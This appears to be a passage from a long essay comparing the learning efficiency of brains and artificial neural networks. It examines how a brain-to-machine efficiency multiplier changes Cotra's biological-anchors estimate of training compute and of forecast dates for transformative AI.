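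This gets worse as the network grows. If N weights matter about equally and the learner nudges all of them at once, the change in the loss is the sum of N effects. When the learner tries to measure one weight's effect, the other N − 1 effects act as noise, typically √(N − 1) times as large as the effect itself. Averaging the noise down to the size of that effect takes about N − 1 trials.

| Number of weights | Noise ÷ signal in one trial | Trials needed to make them equal |
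|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1e14 (low estimate of the brain's synapses) | 10 million | 1e14 |

A person who ran one trial every second until the age of 32 would complete 1e9 trials, 100,000 times too few for 1e14 synapses. Varying the activity of 1e11 neurons instead would reduce the shortfall to a factor of 100. The learner can start making changes before it has an accurate estimate, but it must then take much smaller steps, so it still needs far more experience.

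Backpropagation calculates the exact gradient for a network with a million weights using about as much computation as three forward passes. Without it, a million forward passes would give a rough estimate. If brains learned only from random variation and a general signal of success, artificial networks should learn vastly more from each operation than brains do. But in the game results, professional players and the programs that matched them used similar numbers of operations, so brains probably have a better method.

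### Why neurons can't copy the method exactly

Backpropagation needs things that neurons don't seem to have. To calculate the gradient of the first weight, the bear's network used the value of the sound weight. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so to do the same, the brain would need a second connection running backwards and some way to keep the two equally strong. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021) cites the need for this symmetry, and for keeping errors separate from ordinary activity, as reasons why it is hard to imagine the brain running the basic algorithm.

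Timing is another obstacle. A computer runs the network forwards, stores the activity of every unit, and then runs the errors back while that activity stays fixed. According to *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, learning signals strongly affect the activity of real neurons, so a brain can't hold its prediction fixed while it computes the correction. The paper's model learns continuously, without separate phases.

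Because of these obstacles, the brain can't implement backpropagation exactly, but it could still approximate it. *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2019) notes that networks can learn from quite rough estimates of the gradient.

### Reward signals, random feedback and dendrites

In one family of theories, learning depends on both local activity and reward. A synapse becomes eligible to change when the neurons on both sides fire at nearly the same time, and a chemical such as dopamine then signals whether the outcome was good. Each step is biologically plausible, but the chemical reaches large groups of neurons at once. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, calls such learning inefficient because all the neurons and synapses receive essentially the same signal.

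Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2016, removes the need for matching connections. Errors travel back through fixed random weights, and as the network learns, its forward weights tend to adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. In the bear's network, a feedback weight of 0.3 would give the first weight a gradient of 0.3 instead of 1, too small but in the right direction. A negative feedback weight would initially push it in the wrong direction. *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* suggests a compromise in which the brain uses random variation to train its feedback connections, which then train the rest of the network.

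In other theories, a neuron's shape lets it receive its own error signal. The large pyramidal neurons of the cortex receive sensory signals near the cell body and signals from higher brain areas on distant branches called apical dendrites. In *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (2018), a model stores prediction errors in these dendrites, and a mathematical analysis finds that its learning approximates backpropagation under certain conditions. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that feedback to the dendrites changes synapses by triggering bursts of spikes, and reports that simulated networks can learn complex image recognition this way.

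Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for such signals in mice. Usually nobody knows which neurons should become more active for an animal to improve at a task, so the researchers designed a task where they did know. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in each of six mice. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, activity in the other turned it away, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. The mice improved over the following days, mainly by reducing the activity of the second group.

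The researchers compared the activity in each neuron's distant dendrites with the activity near its cell body. In all six mice, when the error was shrinking, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively active and those of the unhelpful ones relatively quiet. The pattern reversed when the error was growing. If the brain broadcast a single error signal, both groups of neurons should have responded alike. A decoder using the dendritic signals identified rewarded trials 63% of the time and predicted success before it happened 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

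When the researchers used light to switch on cells that inhibit the dendrites, the opposing signals vanished and learning got worse. This is good evidence that the brain doesn't rely on broadcast reward alone, but it doesn't establish that the cortex runs backpropagation. The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not its size, and other algorithms also send each neuron its own signal. Francioni and colleagues say it is unclear how much the signals change synapses and how much they are part of the computation at that moment. The inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, which might have harmed learning in other ways.

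### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

Song and colleagues think the brain may do something better than approximating backpropagation. They study predictive coding networks, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next and separate neurons carry the errors. When the network is given the correct answer, activity throughout the network settles into a pattern that better fits that answer before the weights change. They call this prospective configuration because the neurons first adopt the activity they should have after learning.

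In the bear's network, the river input stays at 1, the sound output at 0 and the salmon-smell output at 1 while the hidden unit settles. The input and the smell each match a hidden activity of 1, and the sound matches 0. The hidden unit takes the average of these three values, two-thirds, which minimises the sum of the squared mismatches. An activity of two-thirds predicts too much sound and too little smell, so the network weakens the sound weight and strengthens the smell weight.

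With a step size of 0.5, the first weight falls to 0.83, the sound weight falls to 0.78 and the smell weight rises to 1.11. The bear now expects a sound of 0.65 and a smell of 0.93. Backpropagation gave nearly the same value for the sound but only 0.80 for the smell. The bear has learned as much about the sound while losing only about a third as much of what it knew about the smell.

Song and colleagues found similar advantages in simulations, after choosing the best step size for each method separately. A 15-layer network learned to classify images in fewer steps with prospective configuration than with backpropagation, and the advantage grew with depth. Prospective configuration also did better when the network had to update after every example, as an animal must. Backpropagation usually averages over a batch of examples because its individual updates are erratic. When a network alternated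 between learning five types of clothing and learning five others, it forgot less of one set while learning the other if it used prospective configuration.

They also used the two rules to simulate an earlier experiment on people. Participants moved a stick towards a target while a force disturbed it, in one direction when the background was blue and in the opposite direction when it was red. In some later test trials, the experimenters paired the red background with the disturbance previously used with blue. This changed how participants moved on the next blue trial, even though they hadn't just seen blue. Prospective configuration can reproduce the effect because the disturbance reactivates the hidden unit for the blue context, allowing its connections to change. In the backpropagation network, that unit stayed inactive and its connections didn't change.

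This is weaker evidence than the mouse experiment because it shows only a match in behaviour, with no observation of the learning rule. A network trained by backpropagation could also reproduce the effect if it received the disturbance as an input and had learned to infer the context from it. The better-supported conclusion is that backpropagation isn't the best possible rule for learning from each example, at least in small networks.

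### The case for artificial networks

Hinton has suggested that backpropagation may nevertheless be better than whatever the brain does. Fortune (2023) reports that he compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the 500 billion to 1 trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT. He said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so perhaps it had a "much better learning algorithm". He described this possible advantage as a better way of getting knowledge into the connections in an interview with Scott Pelley, quoted in Digital Scholarship.

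Hinton's comparison measures knowledge per connection, which depends on how much experience each connection has to store. With 1e14 synapses and 1e9 seconds of life by age 32, a person has 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights for 100 billion subjective seconds of reading, or fewer than two weights per second. It therefore has to fit a lot of knowledge into each weight, while a brain has enough synapses to use them inefficiently. This difference could produce the gap Hinton describes even if the two learning rules were equally good.

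Knowledge per operation is a more useful measure for the forecast. GPT-4's training took about 20 lifetimes of brain computation. If it stores 200 times as much knowledge as one person, it gained ten times as much from each operation as a brain does. This estimate favours the network but is very rough, because Hinton was guessing in conversation and a count of facts ignores the seeing, moving and social judgement that take up much of a brain's activity.

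Artificial networks can also use the same weights in many places, an advantage that doesn't depend on the accuracy of their gradients. Language models apply the same weights to every word, and a convolutional network slides a single edge detector across the whole picture. If the detector is applied at 1,000 positions, one picture gives it 1,000 chances to learn. The visual cortex has different neurons for different parts of the scene, and each set has its own synapses to adjust.

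The other advantage is that identical copies can pool their experience. Thousands of copies can train on different material at the same time, combine their gradients and all receive the same new weights. Each copy gains what the others learn, as Hinton said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan. People have to pass on knowledge through speech and writing, which is much slower.

Pooling shortens training, but the copies together still need as much experience and as many operations. It also has limits, because a copy can't understand the tenth chapter of a textbook until some copy has learned the first nine. The main economic benefit comes after training, when the computation is spread across every copy in use. If developers ran a million copies of a model that took 500 lifetimes of computation to train, each copy's share would be less than a week of one brain's activity. Cotra's training requirement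 doesn't reflect this benefit, because someone must pay for the whole training run before there is a trained model to copy.

### The case for brains

People can often learn something after seeing it once or twice, while networks trained with backpropagation need many more exposures. People also keep learning for decades without losing most of what they knew. A network that trains only on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, as in the clothing test, so developers often mix old examples back in, which uses more computation.

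People also choose what to learn from. A reader who doesn't understand a paragraph can reread it, look up a word or ask somebody. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* describes how an animal that receives a reward has to work out which cue predicted it, in which context that cue matters, and which earlier action earned it. An animal that gets these right can ignore most of what happened. The review proposes that the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, helps the cortex work them out.

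Cotra used a broader version of this argument in 2020. She suggested that people learn efficiently because they use reasoning and sophisticated heuristics to decide how to update on each piece of information, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a "one-size-fits-all" step. For example, someone who hears that a colleague has moved offices changes only that belief and a few that follow from it, whereas SGD applies the same formula to the news as it would to a joke or a misprint. Cotra thought evolution had improved the brain's attention, motivation and plasticity over hundreds of millions of generations.

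But her argument compares two different levels of learning. A person's reasoning about the colleague happens in the activity of neurons, and the rule that then changes each synapse may be as uniform as SGD. A fair argument would compare human reasoning with what a trained network does with new information while it is running.

### Learning without changing the weights

A large language model can learn from the text it reads while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If the text defines an invented word or explains the rules of an unfamiliar game, the model can use that information in its next sentence. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trained the network, but the network takes no gradient steps as it reads, so the limits of SGD don't directly apply to in-context learning.

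In 2020 Cotra saw little evidence of this beyond tasks people already know how to do. The ARC-AGI-3 results of September 2026 are much stronger evidence. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, it usually mastered unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people. It did much worse with only its notes, which suggests much of what it learned during a game was stored in that reasoning.

This answers the claim that a gradient-trained system can't learn quickly, at least for tasks that take minutes, but not the claim about learning over months. A context window of a million tokens holds about 56 hours of reading at five tokens a second, or seven eight-hour working days. After that, the model must either rely on notes and summaries or be retrained, which risks overwriting older knowledge.

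The ability to learn quickly also seems to require a great deal of slow learning beforehand, since small models trained on a child's quantity of words have largely failed to develop it. Cotra expected this and feared that the amount of training required might be enormous. Evolution took at least a generation to select for animals that learned better, so her first guess for the effective horizon length was months or years. She also listed ways to shorten it, such as having people judge a model's immediate behaviour, or training the model on short steps of reasoning that it could combine into longer chains.

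### Saving experience or saving operations

Many of these differences affect the amount of experience a learner needs and the number of operations it performs in different ways.

| Feature | Experience needed | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients instead of random trials | Far less | Far less |
| Using the same weights in many places | Less | Less in total, because there are fewer examples to process |
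| Pooling experience across copies | No change | No change |
| Letting activity settle before weights change | Less, in small networks | More for each example |
| Learning in context | Less for each new task | More in earlier training |
| Choosing what to study | Less | Less, unless choosing costs more than it saves |

Song and colleagues acknowledge that letting the network settle in prospective configuration takes a lot of computation. If settling took 50 steps, each requiring as much computation as one round of backpropagation, a rule that needed a tenth as many examples would still use five times as many operations. They point to newer versions that change the weights after every step and run about as fast as backpropagation, and to analogue hardware that might settle much faster. In Cotra's formula, a better rule reduces the number of examples, but it reduces total computation only if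 the computation per example doesn't rise by as large a factor.

An animal has limited experience to learn from, and a mistake may kill it, so extra computation on each experience is often worth the energy. Developers have had plentiful text but limited processors, so they have preferred methods that use little computation per word. The brain's ability to learn from less data is therefore poor evidence that it learns more from each operation. Song and colleagues' tests can't settle that question for language models, because they compared the learning rules on small networks and simple tasks, and measured progress by the number of examples rather than operations.

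## What evolution built in, and whether engineers must match it

An animal inherits a learning rule, the layout of its brain, a programme for growing that brain, and perhaps some knowledge of the world. Natural selection has been adjusting all of these for more than 500 million years. Many people conclude from this that machines will need far more computation than brains to get the same results.

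That conclusion needs several premises. Selection must have had long enough to refine the abilities that an AI needs, and must have refined them for performance, not mainly to save food. The genome must carry the improvements, so that a newborn starts well ahead of an untrained network. And engineers must have no easier way to get the same abilities, so that they have to rediscover the improvements or make up for them with extra operations.

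Evolution has had much longer to refine some abilities than others. Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* compares the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the chemical fuel of cells. The enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old, all metabolism depends on it, and it may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons are younger, and human reasoning is far younger still. If our ancestors' brains began to grow markedly about 2 million years ago, selection has had around 80,000 generations to refine those larger brains, compared with hundreds of millions for vision and movement. Evolution's lead over engineers should therefore be largest in seeing and moving and smallest in mathematics or planning a research project, a difference that a single multiplier for the whole brain doesn't capture.

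### What newborns know

The psychologist Justin Wood tested inborn vision in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience* (2013). He raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one, turning through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks treat the first conspicuous object they see as a parent and stay near it. In the chicks' second week, Wood showed them the familiar object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another. The chicks could pick out the familiar object even when the new angle changed its appearance considerably.

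One explanation is that evolution built in some grasp of solid shapes. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood tested whether the ability could be learned instead. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what an animal moving around it would see, and trained networks on those images. The networks had very little built-in knowledge of space and learned by treating images seen close together in time as related. They too came to recognise the object from new angles. The networks had one advantage, because the researchers used labelled views to train a simple classifier to read out the answers, and chicks get no labels. Still, some of what looks inborn may come from the animal's data, since a moving chick sees the same object continuously from many nearby positions.

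Experiments on face perception have produced conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When he showed them photographs, they preferred faces to other objects and could tell one face from another. But Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, found that monkeys raised without faces showed no preference for looking at faces and never developed the patches of cortex that normally respond to them. Even in Sugita's experiment, experience quickly changed this ability. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, the animals had trouble telling apart faces of the other kind.

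The best evidence of inborn structure for language comes from deaf children who had no language to copy. Brought together in Nicaraguan schools from the late 1970s, they developed a sign language whose grammar nobody had taught them. The BabyLM models learned much of English grammar from 100 million words, which weakens the claim that a learner needs inborn grammar to acquire an existing language but doesn't explain how children could create a new one.

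Evolution can also provide early training instead of built-in knowledge. In mammals, waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open and help to organise the connections of the visual system. The genome doesn't have to specify those connections individually if it can specify cells that produce useful signals and a rule for learning from them. Engineers can do something similar by training a network on artificial data before real data.

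### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, which makes 750 megabytes in total. A complete wiring list for the brain would be far longer. Naming one of the brain's 1e11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of each of the 1e14 synapses, without the connection strengths, would take 4.6e14 bytes, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

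By one common estimate, only about a tenth of the genome affects an animal's survival or reproduction. That tenth is 75 megabytes, and much of it is for building parts of the body other than the brain, such as the liver and bones. Experience supplies far more data. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) estimates that a human retina can send about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye sends as many bits in ten minutes as the whole genome contains, though most of the eye's bits are repetitive.

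So a newborn can't start with anything like the contents of a trained language model, unless those contents can be described much more briefly. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, or nearly 500 genomes. But the genome doesn't have to list every connection, because it can encode rules for growing them. An instruction to connect every cell of one type to its nearest neighbours of another type can place a billion synapses in a few bytes. The genome also has plenty of room by software standards. A training program of 100,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, takes 4 megabytes, so even the 75 megabytes could hold a great deal that engineers haven't thought of.

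A short description can also be very hard to find. A random 16-byte password fits on one line, but guessing it takes more than 1e38 attempts on average. Evolution's search was easier, though nobody knows by how much, because a slightly better brain helps an animal a little, whereas a nearly correct password is useless. The genome's size therefore limits how much inborn knowledge engineers would have to write down, but not how much computation they might use to search for it.

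### The genome as code

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks engineers won't need to search as evolution did. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code people write to train a program to play Pac-Man, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained program. Engineers do evolution's job by writing the code. On this view, a forecaster should compare training with the 1e24 operations of one lifetime, not the 1e41 of all nervous systems.

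Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves rather than find it by automated search. An automated search has to run each candidate many times, so it works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to design. Image classifiers fit that description, but learning algorithms can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent. People designed even AlphaStar's elaborate training procedure, except perhaps for the values of some settings.

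Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* supports the same comparison. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes one step. In most species, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. People pass some of it on, and Pope calculates that if only one part in 10,000 survives as culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. These figures are illustrative, since an update isn't a fixed amount of information, but they point to a weakness in the evolution anchor. Nearly all of its 1e41 operations went into the daily lives of animals that passed on almost nothing they learned, and no developer would train billions of learners only to delete them all after making one small change to the design.

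One objection is that counting only a single lifetime leaves out what evolution contributed. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's response to Yudkowsky, wrote that people seem to need little data because the brain "comes highly optimized out of the box at birth". Byrnes's comparison can accommodate this, because a training run can also start with good code. But it assumes that engineers will find code as good as the genome, and the commenter argues that they haven't yet.

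Another objection is that training can itself discover a way of learning. Byrnes replied that research on meta-learning had mostly adjusted settings within algorithms that people designed. He conceded that GPT-3 learns in a limited sense as it reads, but he doubted this was enough for general intelligence, because a person can understand something new and build on it a few seconds later. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken that doubt for short tasks.

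People still designed Astra's network and training method, so Astra is not a reason to return to evolution as the right comparison. But its training had to produce both the ability to learn and knowledge, while a child inherits much of the ability to learn. This is a reason to expect training to take more than one lifetime's computation, and so to keep the lifetime multiplier above 1.

### Birds, planes and brute force

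In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes the premise that engineers must match the brain's refinement. He argues that evolution usually produces complex, efficient designs, even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes as well. Animals that save a little energy leave more offspring, and evolution can produce complex designs because no designer has to understand them. Brains would look just as intricate even if a simple neural network ten times their size were enough for transformative AI, so their intricacy is almost no evidence that the engineers' task is hard.

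Computing power can replace refinement, as it did in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Kasparov could consider only a tiny fraction as many, but he chose them far better. Deep Blue also relied on chess knowledge from its designers, but it didn't need a grandmaster's judgement about which moves to ignore.

The same approach failed at Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves per turn instead of about 35. The best programs were still at amateur level shortly before AlphaGo, which learned to judge positions from examples. Yudkowsky uses this history to argue against Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. He calculates that, under this assumption, someone with the methods of 2006 could have played professional Go using only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's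 computation, which he finds absurd. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a faster rate of progress, a threefold gain each year, which would make the factor about 59,000 over ten years. Even that might be too low if the older methods had stopped improving with more computation.

Flight provides an example of each kind, because more engine power could make up for drag but not for a missing control system. A strong engine let the Wright brothers fly with much worse energy efficiency than an albatross. In the autumn of 1903, Samuel Langley twice launched an aircraft that weighed about as much as the Wrights' and had a 52-horsepower engine, at least three times as powerful as theirs. It fell into the Potomac both times. It had a weak frame and no adequate way for the pilot to keep it level, whereas the Wrights had already worked out control with gliders.

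Kokotajlo allows for this. He rejects general appeals to the brain's complexity but accepts arguments that identify a particular ability machines lack and would need. One plausible candidate is learning a job over several months without forgetting the early lessons. This ability is like drag if larger networks will eventually acquire it, and like control if it needs a new design.

Kokotajlo's argument doesn't justify a low multiplier, either. A crude design that succeeds through extra power uses more operations than a brain, so its multiplier is above 1. He gives a reason to expect such a design to work at all, but the comparison with birds doesn't show how much extra power it would need.

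### Limits that engineers don't share

The premise that selection refined brains for performance is only partly true, because evolution worked within limits that don't apply to a data centre. Some of these limits kept down the number of operations a brain performs, while others made it use more for the same task.

| Constraint on brains | Effect on operations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from food | Fewer | Each spike costs energy, so neurons fire rarely |
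| Size of the skull | Fewer | There is room for only so many neurons and connections |
| Slow neurons | More | The brain must consider many possibilities at once instead of one after another |
| Noisy signals | More | Several neurons may have to do the work of one exact component |
| Self-assembly | More | Growth can't place every connection exactly, so the brain makes too many and removes some |
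| No copying of learned connections | More, for learning | Each child has to relearn what its parents knew |
| No redesign from scratch | More | New abilities have to build on old circuits, and every intermediate form has to survive |

Limits on energy and space favour the brain because they select for animals that get more out of each operation, while the other constraints favour the machine. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so the table can't show which has the overall advantage.

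Yudkowsky is confident that the wasteful constraints matter more. He relies especially on the slowness of neurons, which typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can complete only about 100 sequential steps in half a second. Neuroscientists call this rule of thumb the 100-step rule. A 1 GHz chip can complete hundreds of millions of sequential steps in the same time. A fast machine can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for earlier results. He imagines running a spreadsheet on a computer with a billion processors that each tick 100 times a second. The computer might need all of them, but only because each one is so slow.

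Some circuits for walking and breathing send a wave of activity round and round a ring of neurons. A simulation of the ring would have to follow every neuron and synapse, but a programmer who knew what the ring was for could avoid that computation by replacing it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

This saving depends on knowing what a circuit does, and today's networks mostly don't exploit the speed of chips this way. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so information passes through about as many stages for each token as a brain can use under the 100-step rule, with an enormous number of multiplications in parallel at each stage. Models that write out long chains of reasoning take many more steps in sequence, but they run the whole network again for every token. Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about what some future design could achieve, but it is less informative about the multiplier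 for networks that rely, like the brain, on wide, shallow computation.

### Is there a multiplier at all?

Yudkowsky's analogy with the brain's 20 watts implies that no modest factor converts the brain's operations into a machine's. In his view, the computation needed depends on how much people know about building minds, and biology provides a single data point, produced by evolution's utterly different methods. He also rejects the idea that a brain-based estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, because the requirement should fall as knowledge accumulates.

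Cotra's forecast does allow the compute requirement to fall as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky replies that developers will take a different approach altogether, as they did with Go, rather than follow the one she describes with less compute.

In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader objected that evolution and human research search through possible designs in different ways, so anyone using biological anchors has to show that the two searches are related. Another reader answered that they clearly are, because engineers can study brains and deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse engineer them. The first reader replied that research guided by insight still works very differently from evolution. Both have a point, since engineers took ideas for convolutional networks from the visual cortex but derived backpropagation from calculus.

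A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* defended the anchors by saying that this style of reasoning "kinda sorta works" in cases where people know the answer. Those cases were mostly physical devices, and vision and games are better tests. When engineers trained a network on a task that brains also learn, the ratio between machine and brain efficiency has often been within two or three orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky is right that the ratio can be extreme when a machine uses a completely different method, as it does for multiplication.

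Karnofsky thinks human scientists can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, which makes the anchors useful as rough upper limits. He doesn't claim that brains and machine learning systems use computation in the same way. He read Yudkowsky as expecting the first general AI to run software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain, and said he wouldn't bet on that happening in the coming decades. His doubt looks less justified now that Mistral Large 4 does skilled work with far fewer operations than the central estimate for the brain, though it lacks many human abilities.

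An upper limit is only valid if the method behind it can work. Yudkowsky suspected that it couldn't, and expected a brain-sized network of GPT-3's design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Progress since then has counted against that expectation. Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that progress had mostly come from more computation and measurable gains in efficiency, without the kind of paradigm shift he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. This progress isn't an exact test of Yudkowsky's expectation, because developers also changed the design. Yudkowsky had mentioned mixtures of experts, the design Mistral Large 4 uses, as an example of a technique that might change how training uses computation, though he doubted that it would prove useful. Cotra's method can treat the computation this design saves as a lower multiplier, but her formula assumed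 that a network's size and the computation needed to run it would rise together, which isn't true of mixtures of experts.

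## How far the multiplier moves the forecast

The efficiency multiplier affects the forecast in two steps. It changes how much compute it takes to train a transformative model, which then changes the year in which a developer could afford to train one. Cotra's formula handles the first step:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

For the short-horizon anchor, her central values are 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for the running cost F, 32 subjective seconds for the horizon H, 3e14 for the parameter count P and about 1,700 for K. P to the power of 0.8 is about 4e11, so the model needs 1,700 × 4e11, or roughly 7e14, training examples. Each example takes 32 × 1e16 FLOP, for a total of about 2e32 FLOP.

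Because P is set at about F/30, raising the multiplier from 10 to 100 means 6.3 times as many examples, each needing ten times as much compute. Training compute therefore rises 63-fold, or 1.8 OOM, whatever H and K are. Doubling the multiplier raises training compute 3.5-fold, and raising it a hundredfold raises training compute 4,000-fold.

The 30 in F/30 is a rough choice. Cotra reasoned that ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and that a transformative model would run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. A model with F at 1e16 could therefore have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She leaned towards the lower half of that range because she expected researchers to limit the parameter count so that they would need less training data. Moving from one end of the range to the other changes training compute about 1,600-fold, as much as a 60-fold change in the multiplier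 would.

### The formula and the stated medians

The formula gives 2e32 FLOP, about 20 times the median of 1e31 that Cotra states for the short-horizon anchor. Most of the difference seems to come from the number of examples. Her central values give 7e14 examples, but a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, her 2022 post, gives her report's median as 2.2e13. With that number, the formula gives 7e30 FLOP, close to her figure. The two example counts may differ because Cotra drew F, P, K and the exponent from probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians when the distributions are skewed or related to one another.

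Rounding may also contribute. Each of the three horizons is about 1,000 times the one before, so adjacent medians should also be about 1,000-fold apart. Cotra's medians of 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 are more than 3,000-fold apart, while the 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37 in Epoch AI's summary are only about 300-fold apart. True medians near 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would fit both sets if Cotra rounded the outer two away from the middle one and Epoch AI rounded them towards it. The formula's totals would then be about seven times too high at every horizon. None of this changes the 63-fold ratio.

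### Must a larger model need more data?

Almost half of the 1.8 OOM comes from the assumption that larger models need more examples. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a shorter calculation, supports a similar figure. It derives the most compute-efficient mix of model size and data from published scaling laws, which are equations for how a network's errors fall as it gets larger or sees more data. With that mix, training compute grows as model size to a power between 1.5 and 2, so a tenfold larger model needs 32 to 100 times the compute. The estimate relies heavily on Cotra's ideas and data, so it isn't fully independent.

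It also compares trained networks with brains in its own way, by assuming that a brain performs as well as a network of the same computing power trained until it stops improving. A network trained to reach a given performance with the least compute stops well before that point, and has to be 2 to 2.25 times larger to perform equally well. If that factor replaced Cotra's 10, the estimated training compute would fall about 16-fold. The calculation assumes that brains and artificial networks are otherwise equally well designed, so it leaves out the engineering gap that Cotra wanted to include.

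Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla language model, later found in 2022 that training data should grow in direct proportion to model size. That raises the exponent from 0.8 to 1, so a tenfold higher multiplier increases training compute a hundredfold. One commenter puts the best ratio at about 30 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Cotra's 3e14 parameters would need about 1e16 tokens, 14 times as many examples as her formula gives.

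Cotra took this as a reason for somewhat longer timelines, which puzzled several readers because Chinchilla was a way to train good models with less compute. Another commenter explained that the effect depends on what one holds fixed. If a transformative model must be as large as a brain, needing more data per parameter increases the compute required to train it, but if it only has to reach a certain level of performance, a better training method reduces that compute.

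The second view makes the multiplier less important. Brains can't easily get more data, because that would take a longer life or faster senses, so they may be larger than a machine with plentiful data would need to be. One participant in the same discussion went further and argued that ability depends mainly on model size multiplied by training time. If that were exactly true, a model a tenth the size could train ten times as long and become equally able, and the multiplier would not affect training compute. The participant added that the larger model would still learn faster from new data, and considered it more intelligent for that reason. The 63-fold figure therefore depends on Cotra's premise that brain size determines model size.

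### From compute to years

At Cotra's 2020 rates, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the amount required about as fast. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every 2 years after 2025. Together, these trends double effective compute 1.3 times a year, where effective compute is the amount of computation a developer can afford after allowing for better algorithms. A 63-fold increase is about six doublings, which take about 4.6 years.

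The same error in the multiplier shifts a later forecast by more years, because progress slows over time. Once spending reaches Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP, only 0.8 doublings a year remain, so the same six doublings take 7.5 years. She also expected computation prices to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, which would take about 50 years at her rate. After that, only algorithms could improve, and a tenfold higher multiplier would delay the forecast by 15 years.

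The table shows how much a tenfold higher multiplier delays the forecast date at different growth rates. The delays are calculated from the stated rates, not from a new run of Cotra's model.

| Assumed growth | Effective compute per year | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 rates, spending constant | 1.7-fold | 7.5 |
| Cotra's 2020 rates, spending doubling every 2 years | 2.5-fold | 4.6 |
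| The same, with algorithms halving the requirement every 16 months | 3.1-fold | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 | 10.7-fold | 1.7 |
| Training compute growing fivefold and algorithms improving threefold | 15-fold | 1.5 |

The 16-month figure comes from Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress, a study that tracked how much compute image classifiers needed to match a 2012 network. She lengthened it because researchers could aim directly at that benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress on training a transformative model. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and that the image task was easy, with most of the simple gains already made.

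The 10.7-fold figure is the product of 3.6-fold growth in computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms. Computation for the largest training runs may have grown faster than 3.6-fold a year. It rose from 3e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, or a little over fourfold a year, which is slightly below the fivefold rate in the last row.

Cotra's multiplier ranges from 0.01 to 10,000, and moving from the central value of 10 to either end changes training compute by 5.4 OOM. That makes the forecast date about 14 years earlier or later at her 2020 rates with growing spending, or about five years at the recent rate of 10.7-fold growth a year. One step in deriving the multiplier of 10 added 2 OOM for inferior human designs. Leaving it out would make the short-horizon date nine years earlier at her rates, or three and a half years earlier at the recent rate.

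All these conversions assume that developers can get enough data. The commenter who quoted the 22 trillion figure compared it with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, and suggested filling the gap with audio, video and human feedback. If data ran out first, cheaper computation would do less to bring the forecast date forward.

### Why the overall median moves less

A higher multiplier affects only some of the hypotheses in Cotra's forecast by the full 1.8 OOM.

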